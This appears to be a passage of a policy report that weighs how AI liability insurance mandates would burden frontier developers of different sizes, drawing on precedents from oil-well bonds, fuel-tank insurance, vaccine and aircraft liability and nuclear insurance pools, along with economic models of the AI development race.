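| Developer and date | Yearly sales | $300m policy at 10%, as a share of sales | $2bn policy at 10%, as a share of sales |
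|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $68bn | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | $50bn | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Mistral, late 2026 | $1bn | 3% | 20% |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 | $2bn | 1.5% | 10% |
| Cohere, mid-2025 | $100m | 30% | 200% |
| Mistral, mid-2025 | $30m | 100% | 667% |

The 2026 figures support Trout's prediction that the major developers could afford the premiums. A premium of $200m a year would be about 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing, and Anthropic now earns that much in little more than a day. OpenAI loses the same amount in a day and a half at its latest rate of operating loss, and Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX as much every two days. Even a $20bn policy, at $2bn a year, would add only a tenth to Anthropic's computing bill.

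The older rows weaken the idea that a mandate would hardly matter. In mid-2025 the same policy would have cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales, and about eighteen months later it would cost a third of one per cent. Anthropic's investors would probably have paid the premium, since the company was already spending billions on computing. But a premium that looks trivial for today's leaders might have been a serious burden to one of them not long ago. A company that could replace one of them may now look like Mistral or Cohere.

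### The developers in between

The developers most likely to be affected by an insurance mandate have enough money to train advanced models but not enough to ignore premiums of $200m a year. Mistral is the clearest example. Five years of premiums would cost it $1bn, more than it borrowed to buy its 13,800 GPUs. At the roughly $60,000 a chip that the loan implies, one year's premium would buy about 3,300 more. Mistral would also be paying premiums while it expands, since it plans to raise its computing capacity in Europe to 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030.

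Insurers might charge Mistral more than 10%, because it publishes its models' weights, but a law might not cover it at all. Trout's narrow mandate would cover only the few developers at the very front, which may not include Mistral. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* describes the money as support for frontier research, and Mistral's chief executive expects to have about as much computing as the Chinese laboratories. Mistral could also avoid a purely American mandate by giving up its American customers, though it says North America is one of its fastest-growing regions.

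Cohere and a new laboratory without sales are in a similar position. A laboratory that had raised $3bn and spent $1bn a year could operate for three years without a mandate and two and a half with one. Losing those six months could decide whether it finishes its next model before it needs more money from investors.

A revenue threshold of $500m, like the one in the Illinois audit law, would exempt some of these companies from the mandate. The table compares this threshold with the previous section's rule of $20m of cover for every $100m of sales, here capped at $2bn. Premiums are all 10% of the cover.

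| Developer | Yearly sales | $2bn policy for everyone | $2bn policy above $500m of sales | Cover that grows with sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68bn | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Mistral | $1bn | $200m | $200m | $20m |
| Hypothetical growing start-up | $600m | $200m | $200m | $12m |
| Cohere, on its mid-2025 sales | $100m | $200m | Nothing | $2m |
| New laboratory | None | $200m | Nothing | Nothing |

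The threshold would exempt Cohere and the new laboratory, but probably not Mistral. It is uncertain when Mistral would have to insure, because annual recurring revenue is projected from a recent rate of sales and can be much higher than a company's revenue for the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50bn, for example, but it forecast only $35bn for the whole of 2026. At the same ratio, Mistral's 2026 revenue would be about $700m and it would have to insure. If Mistral were growing much faster than OpenAI, its 2026 revenue might fall below $500m, and the law would apply to it a year later.

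The threshold also penalises growth. Suppose a start-up keeps half of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. Just below $500m of sales, it has $250m left for research and everything else. Just above, it pays the $200m premium and has $50m left. It would need $900m of sales to be as well off as it was just below the threshold. Such a company might turn customers away for a time, or sell itself to a larger developer that already had a policy. The largest developers passed $500m long ago and would never face this choice.

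Cover that grows with sales would avoid the sudden jump. Mistral would pay $20m a year for $200m of cover, an amount within the range that insurers told Trout they might sell. Without the $2bn ceiling, Anthropic would need about $13.6bn of cover, which nobody offers. Even $2bn is at least four times what Trout thinks the market can supply. Such a mandate would therefore work for the middle group first, and for the leaders only if a mutual or a compulsory pool supplied the cover that the market could not.

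If lawmakers let developers meet a $2bn requirement with their own money, the leaders could do so easily. Anthropic would have to set aside 1.5% of its June holdings, while Mistral would have to lock up 58% of its record funding round. A mutual like the one Trout proposes would require less. A $400m share would take 0.3% of Anthropic's holdings and about 12% of Mistral's round, but Mistral would still give up money that could buy about 6,600 GPUs.

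## What happened when other industries faced stricter liability or insurance rules

No frontier developer has operated under any of the proposed rules, so predictions about who would leave the industry rely on theory and developers' current finances. Oil producers, petrol stations, vaccine makers and nuclear operators have faced similar rules, and economists have measured how many left their industries and whether accidents became less common.

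### Stricter liability with nothing added

Shavell's theory predicts that stricter liability alone can draw small firms into dangerous work, because they have little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* by studying jobs that can make workers ill many years later, as work with asbestos did. A large company could hand such a job to a small one, which might have closed by the time the workers sued. Using data on the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they found that stricter liability was associated with substantially more small corporations in risky sectors. Later writers usually cite an increase of about 20% in the number of small corporations. Ringleb and Wiggins attribute the change to new liability rules in the early 1970s, but federal safety and environmental rules also changed in those years,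 and small firms may have found them easier to avoid.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* tests the effect of strict liability on harm by comparing toxic releases across American states, some of which made polluters strictly liable under their own versions of Superfund, the federal clean-up law. After allowing for the possibility that states with bad pollution were more likely to adopt strict liability, the study finds that it made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have moved into the riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. The two studies agree that liability can push dangerous work towards small firms, but disagree about whether it increases the number of small firms.

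A tiny company could not afford the computing needed to train a frontier model, but a developer could license its model to a thinly funded company that ran the riskiest services, such as unsupervised agents in biology laboratories. The companies in Ringleb and Wiggins's study also benefited from a long delay, because owners had decades to take out the profits before workers fell ill. That advantage would be smaller in AI, where an accident might happen within months of a model's release.

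### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Oil wells that have stopped producing can leak methane and contaminate groundwater, so companies have to seal them. A company that goes bankrupt before doing so leaves "orphan" wells for the state to seal. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a promise by a bank or specialist company to pay up to a fixed amount if the operator doesn't clean up. According to the Texas House Research Organization, the bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. An operator with a clean record who could not find a bond at a reasonable price could instead pay $1,000 a year.

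*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects of Texas's bond requirement. The bond became compulsory for each company at its first yearly licence renewal after February 2002. Texas had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose theirs, and Boomhower could compare those that renewed just before the rule took effect with those that renewed just after. As a check, he also compared Texas with Louisiana, which did not change its rules.

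Boomhower's *Online Appendix* divides the companies into five equal groups by output. The revenue column gives the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of yearly revenue, in 2010 dollars.

| Size group | Revenue at the top of the group | Share leaving in 2001 | Share leaving in 2002 | Extra exits compared with Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% | 24.8 points |
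| Second | $86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 13.7 points |
| Third | $251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 10.8 points |
| Fourth | $1m | 6.4% | 9.2% | 2.2 points (could be chance) |
| Largest fifth | $2.3bn | 7.0% | 7.1% | None |

Across companies of all sizes, the rule raised the share leaving in its first year by about 5 to 7.5 percentage points. About 6,000 companies came up for renewal each year, so roughly 300 to 450 left because of the rule. In 2003 the share leaving fell to 5.5%, below its level before the rule, so some of the companies that left in 2002 would probably have left a little later anyway.

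The bond was cheap by the standards of the AI proposals, but not for these companies. Some operators could get one only by depositing the full amount in cash. At a 10% cost of capital, a $25,000 deposit costs $2,500 a year, which is over 9% of revenue even for the highest-revenue company in the smallest group. That is about half the share of sales that a $200m premium would take from Mistral. The fixed requirement had almost no effect on the largest companies, but in one year it drove out between about a tenth and a quarter of the smallest. The lower estimate comes from comparing Texan companies that renewed before and after the rule, and the higher one from comparing Texas with Louisiana.

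The environmental gains were large. Companies that left Texas had been abandoning about 16 wells a month, and after the rule they abandoned about three. Orphan wells fell by 65% and violations of water-protection rules by 25%, weighted by the number of leases each company operated. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the blowout figures don't show which companies improved.

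Some of the gain came from better practice and some from a change in who ran the wells. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that companies with the worst records left the market and rule-abiding large companies took over much of the production. Among the smallest 60% of companies, 15.6% of leases changed operators during the year the rule arrived, against 9% in neighbouring years. Among their best leases, 12.8% changed operators that year, against 3.9% in neighbouring years. Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by only about 5%. Boomhower concludes that most of this lost output moved to larger companies and that the rest was expensive production that may have cost society more than it was worth.

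The Texas bond rule for well operators is the best evidence that a solvency rule can exclude mostly the right firms. It also complicates the earlier calculation that a $2bn policy would hardly change the behaviour of a developer able to cause $200bn of harm. Sealing a well now typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a $25,000 bond covers between 1.4% and 12.5% of the cost of sealing ten. The rule worked anyway, probably because the companies selling the bonds checked operators' finances and safety records first. That supports Trout's hope that an insurer's scrutiny matters more than the size of the policy.

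However, bond sellers could judge oil operators easily, because thousands of them had drilled in Texas for decades and the state kept records of their violations. An AI insurer would have to judge a handful of companies with no comparable history. Oil also sells at a world price, so losing several hundred Texan producers hardly affected buyers, whereas customers would notice if a rule removed one frontier developer out of five. A large oil company could take over a small one's wells and keep them pumping, but a large AI developer that bought a failing rival might abandon the different approach that made the rival valuable.

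Bonds also didn't stop liabilities from moving to firms that can't pay them. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023 for NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). In a typical year, 8% of wells changed hands. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and sales to small companies had the worst results. Not all the sales are attempts to escape liability, because small buyers may also keep a poor well going for longer thanks to their lower costs. The AI counterpart would be a rich developer selling an ageing model, and the responsibility for it, to a company with no money.

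### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency began to require the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for a leak, usually with cover of at least $1m per accident. Many owners ran small businesses, and cleaning up a bad leak could cost more than the station would ever earn. They protested that insurance was scarce and expensive and that many stations would close. Many states responded by setting up public funds, paid for mainly by a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. Owners could join for about $100 a tank each year, and the fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one.

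By the mid-1990s, the state funds that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks were insolvent in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised the tax that financed its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required tank owners to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds, using 14 years of records on about 236,000 tanks. The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to its neighbours. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years and about $400m saved in clean-up costs.

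Prices explain much of the improvement. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the savings from a double-walled tank had a present value of more than $5,300, while the tank cost at most about $3,000 extra. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical three-tank system from 1975. Two others charged $3,800 and $5,610 for it, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new system.

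Michigan's switch to compulsory insurance doesn't seem to have caused mass closures. Between 1990 and 2003, the number of sites with tanks fell by about 7% a year in Michigan, 7% in Illinois and 6% in Indiana. These averages include the five years before the switch, so there could have been a modest wave of extra closures that they don't show. Still, the protesters of the 1980s had predicted far more closures than that. By the time Michigan made insurance compulsory, premiums were a manageable expense for most stations.

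Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, give two reasons why insurance worked better than the alternatives. Fines after a leak do little to deter a small firm that can declare bankruptcy, and maintenance rules fail if the regulator has too few inspectors. Under an insurance mandate, the regulator only has to check a certificate. Their argument applies to AI as long as the insurer knows what to look for. Tank insurers did, because a tank's age, material and number of walls predict leaks, and an inspector can verify all three. Insurers could also use federal technical standards to judge tanks, and in the early years many refused to cover tanks that did not meet them.

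Fuel tanks otherwise differ from frontier AI. Insurers had hundreds of thousands of tanks to learn from, and the average leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, well within a $1m policy. The state funds are a more useful comparison. They kept small owners in business while private insurers learned to price the risk, which took less than a decade. But the funds charged a flat fee, which did nothing to reward safety, and they ran out of money. A compulsory pool that charged all AI developers the same rate would risk the same problems. Public funds are also hard to close once an industry relies on them. More than 30 states still had one around 2011, and owners still relied mainly on insurance or state funds when the EPA (2014) reviewed the policies.

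### Childhood vaccines and light aircraft

Unlike the firms that left in Texas, most of which were small, the vaccine makers that left the American market in the 1980s were mostly large drug companies that could have paid damages. Parents were suing over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that the whooping cough component had caused brain damage. Later research did not support most of these claims, but the companies still had to defend themselves. By the end of 1984 only one company, Lederle, was selling the vaccine nationally, and federal health officials asked doctors to postpone older children's boosters to save doses. A dose had cost well under $1 at the start of the decade. In 1986 Lederle charged $11.40 and said that $8 of this was for lawsuits.

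Richard Manning's *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994) compared the price of a vaccine that included a whooping cough component with that of a similar vaccine without it, which attracted few lawsuits. Manning attributed most of the first vaccine's price increase to litigation. The comparison is persuasive because the two vaccines had the same makers, buyers and factories.

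Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Before suing, families must take their claim to a special court, which awards compensation from a fund without requiring proof of fault. The fund has paid out more than $5bn. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against, so a combined vaccine against three diseases is taxed at $2.25. This design helps new companies because the tax is proportional to sales and they don't need a reserve for lawsuits. A company that sells 100,000 doses of the combined vaccine pays $225,000, while one that sells 10 million pays $22.5m.

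The law did not bring the manufacturers back. By one widely quoted count, 17 companies made vaccines for the American market in 1980 and five did in 2004. Over the longer period, low prices and expensive factories probably mattered as much as lawsuits, so liability may not explain every exit. The tax is also the same for a safe vaccine and a less safe one. This is tolerable because the Food and Drug Administration examines every vaccine before it goes on sale, but no American regulator has the power to approve AI models.

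American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. A plane can fly for 40 years, so a manufacturer might face a suit over one it had sold decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed building piston-engined planes, and by 2000 the industry was shipping about 2,800 aircraft a year.

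That was three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the peak. Fuel prices, tax changes and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales. The law gave most relief to manufacturers with many old aircraft in use, since new companies had no old aircraft to be sued over. A limit on how long AI developers are liable for old models would likewise help established developers most.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes became less likely to have an accident once they passed the 18-year limit and their manufacturers were no longer liable. Their evidence suggests that owners and pilots took more care when they couldn't expect compensation from the manufacturer. This is a reason for caution about rules that put all the liability on the developer, because a business that uses a model can also prevent some accidents. The finding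 doesn't apply to bystanders, who don't control how the plane is flown.

One vaccine was a small part of a large drug company's business, so dropping it cost little. Anthropic and OpenAI could not drop their models without closing. The two cases are better guides to what developers might do with products that earn little and carry a lot of risk, such as open-weight models or services for hospitals, which a rich company can drop while keeping the rest of its business.

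### Suppliers of medical implants

A company may also stop supplying other businesses because it could be sued over what they do with its product. In the 1980s a small firm called Vitek made jaw implants containing Teflon bought from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on its defence than it had earned from the Teflon, which was worth a few cents per implant. In January 1993 it wrote to its customers that it was changing its policy on supplying implant makers, and complained of unpredictable and excessive costs. Galasso and Luo reprint the letter.

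*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied a rise in liability risk for companies that supplied medical implant makers with polymers, the plastics used in implants. After the risk rose, patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not change significantly.

Engine, the start-up lobby, predicted this pattern when it argued that liability for model developers would hurt the companies that build on their models. Suppose a hospital software start-up pays a developer $24,000 a year for access, and the developer expects lawsuits over the software to cost it $100,000 a year. The developer would do best to cut off the start-up. Trout's proposal to make the developer solely liable for catastrophes would protect the start-up from lawsuits, but it could make the developer more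 selective about whom it supplies. Unlike DuPont, which earned the same few cents whatever happened, a developer can watch how customers use its model, charge risky ones more and withdraw access from the worst.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo's study of lawsuits over medical devices, finds narrower damage. The decline after lawsuits did not spread to other kinds of device, and companies' patenting did not slow. The lawsuits also appear to have led companies to develop safer devices. The difference from DuPont's case is plausible because a company sued over its own product can redesign it, while DuPont could not redesign another company's implant. Liability does the most damage to innovation when it falls on a party that earns little from the risky use and can't make it safer.

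### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 the nuclear industry had no loss record, and a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7bn of property damage. American insurers together could offer $60m of cover, less than 1% of the property damage. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would not go ahead on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act added a government guarantee of $500m and limited everyone's combined liability to $560m.

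Congress has since replaced the government's guarantee with one from the industry. Each site with a large reactor must now carry $500m of private insurance, bought from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, the operator of every large US reactor must contribute up to about $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if legal costs require it, in instalments of no more than about $25m a year. Operators pay nothing into this second layer until there is an accident. With about 95 reactors, it would raise $15bn, or nearly $16bn with the surcharge. Liability is capped at the total of the two layers, and the Act commits Congress to decide how to compensate victims for anything more.

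The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes, leaving out the surcharge.

| Cost of the accident | Insurers pay | Reactor operators pay | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5bn | $500m | $4.5bn, or $47m per reactor over two years | Nothing |
| $100bn | $500m | $15bn, or $158m per reactor over about six and a half years | $84.5bn |

The insurance covers anyone victims might sue, including the companies that designed and built the reactor, so all claims end up with the same insurers. This is the effect Trout wants from exclusive liability. Whether the operator is liable normally depends on state law. In an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", however, the operator gives up most defences, including that it took reasonable care, and so becomes strictly liable.

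That provision has never applied. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators decided that the accident did not meet the definition. Insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer, and no accident has triggered the second. Trout's definition of a Critical AI Occurrence would probably cover a comparable near miss, because it includes events that easily could have caused a catastrophe, though someone would still have to decide what "easily" meant.

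**Whether the law eased entry.** The Price-Anderson Act's liability cap and government guarantee removed an obstacle that manufacturers had called decisive, and American utilities went on to build more than a hundred reactors. But manufacturers had reason to exaggerate, and we don't know how many reactors would have been built without the Act. Orders also dried up in the late 1970s while the cap was still in force. Japan adopted unlimited liability for its operators in 1961 and built more than 50 reactors. Its experience is also inconclusive, because Japanese law provided for state help after a large accident, and the state rescued the operator of the Fukushima plant after 2011. Investors in both countries therefore had reason to expect that someone else would pay for a disaster.

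Insurance is now a minor expense for nuclear operators. A site with one reactor pays a little over $1m a year for its $500m of cover, or about a quarter of 1% of the limit. Insurers told Trout that they might charge AI developers 6% to 10%, or $30m to $50m for the same cover. Nuclear operators owe a fixed sum per reactor regardless of their wealth, but reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the second layer, and several medium-sized ones on one site can count as a single reactor. A company with a new, small design can therefore enter the market without having to help pay for accidents at its larger competitors' reactors.

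Private nuclear cover has not grown in real terms, despite nearly 70 years of inspections and a very good loss record. The insurance pool offered $60m in 1957, worth about $670m in 2024 money, and now offers $500m. All cover beyond that has come from the operators' own promises. Supporters of an AI mandate often expect private cover to grow once insurers gain experience, but the nuclear record supports that expectation less than the tank insurers' record does.

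The Price-Anderson cap on liability subsidises nuclear operators because they do not pay for losses above it. The subsidy's yearly value is the chance each year of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average loss beyond it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated about $22m a year per reactor under the 1988 rules. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their calculation and got about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated about $600,000. For 95 reactors, these estimates come to roughly $2.1bn, $220m and $57m a year, not adjusted for inflation between the studies.

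A large reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. The highest estimate of the subsidy comes to about $2.75 per megawatt-hour and the lowest to less than 8 cents, while wholesale electricity usually sells for tens of dollars. Even the highest subsidy would rarely determine whether a plant made money. If the cap eased entry, it did so mainly by making the risk acceptable to manufacturers and lenders who would not have taken it at any price. A cap on AI liability could work the same way, in which case an estimate of the subsidy alone would understate the cap's effect on the number of developers.

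The subsidy for AI could also be very large. Suppose a developer's worst accident would cost $200bn more than the cap. The cap is then worth $200,000 a year to the developer if the chance of that accident is one in a million each year, and $200m if the chance is one in 1,000. Engineers can narrow that range for a reactor by studying how its pumps and valves fail, though their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 30, and nobody has a comparable method for a frontier model.

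Trout argues that nuclear insurers and the operators' own organisations made plants safer. The insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, has no competitor for liability cover, so it can send engineers to inspect plants and share its advice without losing customers. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which competes with the pool for some other kinds of cover. The mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

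Insurance probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for the success of self-regulation in the nuclear industry. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island and 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act. Trout himself lists peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked. A federal regulator also had power over every plant. Without such a regulator, a mutual insurer for AI companies might find it much harder to discipline a member.

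Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a risk that has no loss record and could exceed insurers' capital, but a nuclear-style pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers divided the $15bn second layer equally, each would owe $3bn, which is most of the $3.5bn that Mistral raised in its record funding round. Mistral would owe less if shares were based on sales. If it split the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to the sales given in the previous section, Mistral would owe about $126m, OpenAI $6.3bn and Anthropic $8.6bn. Members would not have to pay in advance, so a newcomer could join for far less than the $400m share of a developers' mutual. The regulator would have to check that each member could raise the money when it was due.

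Nuclear operators can promise to help pay for an accident at another company's reactor because people keep buying electricity afterward. Most reactors kept running after Three Mile Island, and many of their owners could pass their costs on to customers. An AI catastrophe might shut down the whole industry for a time, especially if developers had trained their models in similar ways and the models might share the same fault. The surviving developers would then owe billions of dollars just as their sales stopped and their investors withdrew.

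## Whether fewer developers would mean less risk

AI developers are racing each other to build the most capable models, so the loss of one might change how carefully the rest work. By contrast, when several hundred Texan oil producers closed, the others had no reason to drill more or less carefully. Several researchers have modelled the AI race, and in most of their models having fewer competitors reduces the danger. The size of the reduction depends on which competitors leave, and having only a few developers creates other risks.

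### The racing model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

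In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But with n teams, the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one in n races the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by cutting safety.

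The table applies their formulas to a milder enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, cutting corners can easily decide the race, and when μ is 5, ability mostly decides it.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

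Adding teams makes the race safer in only one of these cases, when each team knows its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

Frontier developers probably come closest to the last row, because public tests show roughly how good each company's models are. But a developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. OpenAI revealed one in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

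### How much a smaller field would slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business.

| Labs | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
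|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts and only the comparisons between the rows are informative. In this version, reducing five labs to four does not change the risk, because labs race as fast as they can in both cases. Reducing three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and a common limit on the three lowers it by 69 points.

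The reason lies in how much a month's delay has to achieve before a lab will accept it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, in which a total of 1% means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month only if the delay reduces this total by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab win the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the threshold for accepting a month's delay is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Under a rule covering the whole industry it would be 0.25%, because the rule would count the danger to every lab and ignore customers that one lab takes from another. Two labs are more willing to wait than three, but their threshold is still far above the industry-wide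 one.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms put more into speed when the industry is more fragmented, and above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

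With fewer competitors than the critical number, richer firms are safer because they can afford both speed and safety, but with more competitors, richer firms are more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. An insurance mandate might limit the number, but it would take money from the remaining firms. This would hardly matter to Anthropic, but it could matter to a poorer developer that barely managed to stay in the market.

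### The least cautious developer

More developers can also mean more danger even when they aren't racing each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider actors who all want what is best for everyone, but any one of whom can act alone. If each relies on its own judgment, the action happens too often, because it takes only one actor who underestimates the harm. The winner's curse described earlier is the commercial version, in which the most optimistic developer gets the market.

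Suppose releasing a model would do either $10bn of net harm or $10bn of net good. Each developer independently estimates the effect, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of $10bn, and releases the model if the estimate is positive.

| Developers able to release it | Chance that a harmful model gets out | Chance that a good model gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
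| 3 | 40% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | Nearly 100% |

More developers would release more good models as well as more harmful ones. If both kinds are equally common, the outcome is as good with two developers as with one, a little worse with three and much worse with ten. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the restraint that Bostrom and his co-authors recommend, and says that they concede this.

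Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't apply to every group of independent actors. A developer that knows it may be the most optimistic can ask for stronger evidence before it acts. If each of three developers released the model only when its estimate exceeded $6bn, a harmful model would be released 16% of the time and a good one 96%. That is as safe as having a single developer and does more good. But a race discourages this restraint, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

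One developer's restraint can fail even in a small field. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of them, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Excluding every small developer would have made no difference. A sole developer's refusal would have been harder to get around, but so would its decision to agree.

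### Watching and bargaining

A small group of developers should find it easier than a large one to reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Three companies form only three pairs that need to watch each other, while ten form 45. Friedman's shared liability would also give the companies a financial reason to watch each other.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too.

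If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. The same reasoning works for more than two firms. If firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, each may keep racing until disaster because the other does. A firm that stops could fall far behind before its rival responds. If the firms also doubt each other's good sense enough, they always race to disaster.

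The number of developers matters more when they are unsure whether they can trust each other. Suppose each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop if the others did. A developer with one rival can then be 90% confident that a pause would hold, but a developer with nine rivals can be only 39% confident.

Timing may limit what developers can agree on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of two firms, equally advanced rivals both pause if their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but both race once it is far beyond that. A smaller field would therefore help most if it came early, before the technology became very dangerous.

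A small group can also agree to hide its mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. Trout recounts that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who feared more bad publicity. These operators also policed each other through the inspection institute described earlier.

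### The risks of a small field

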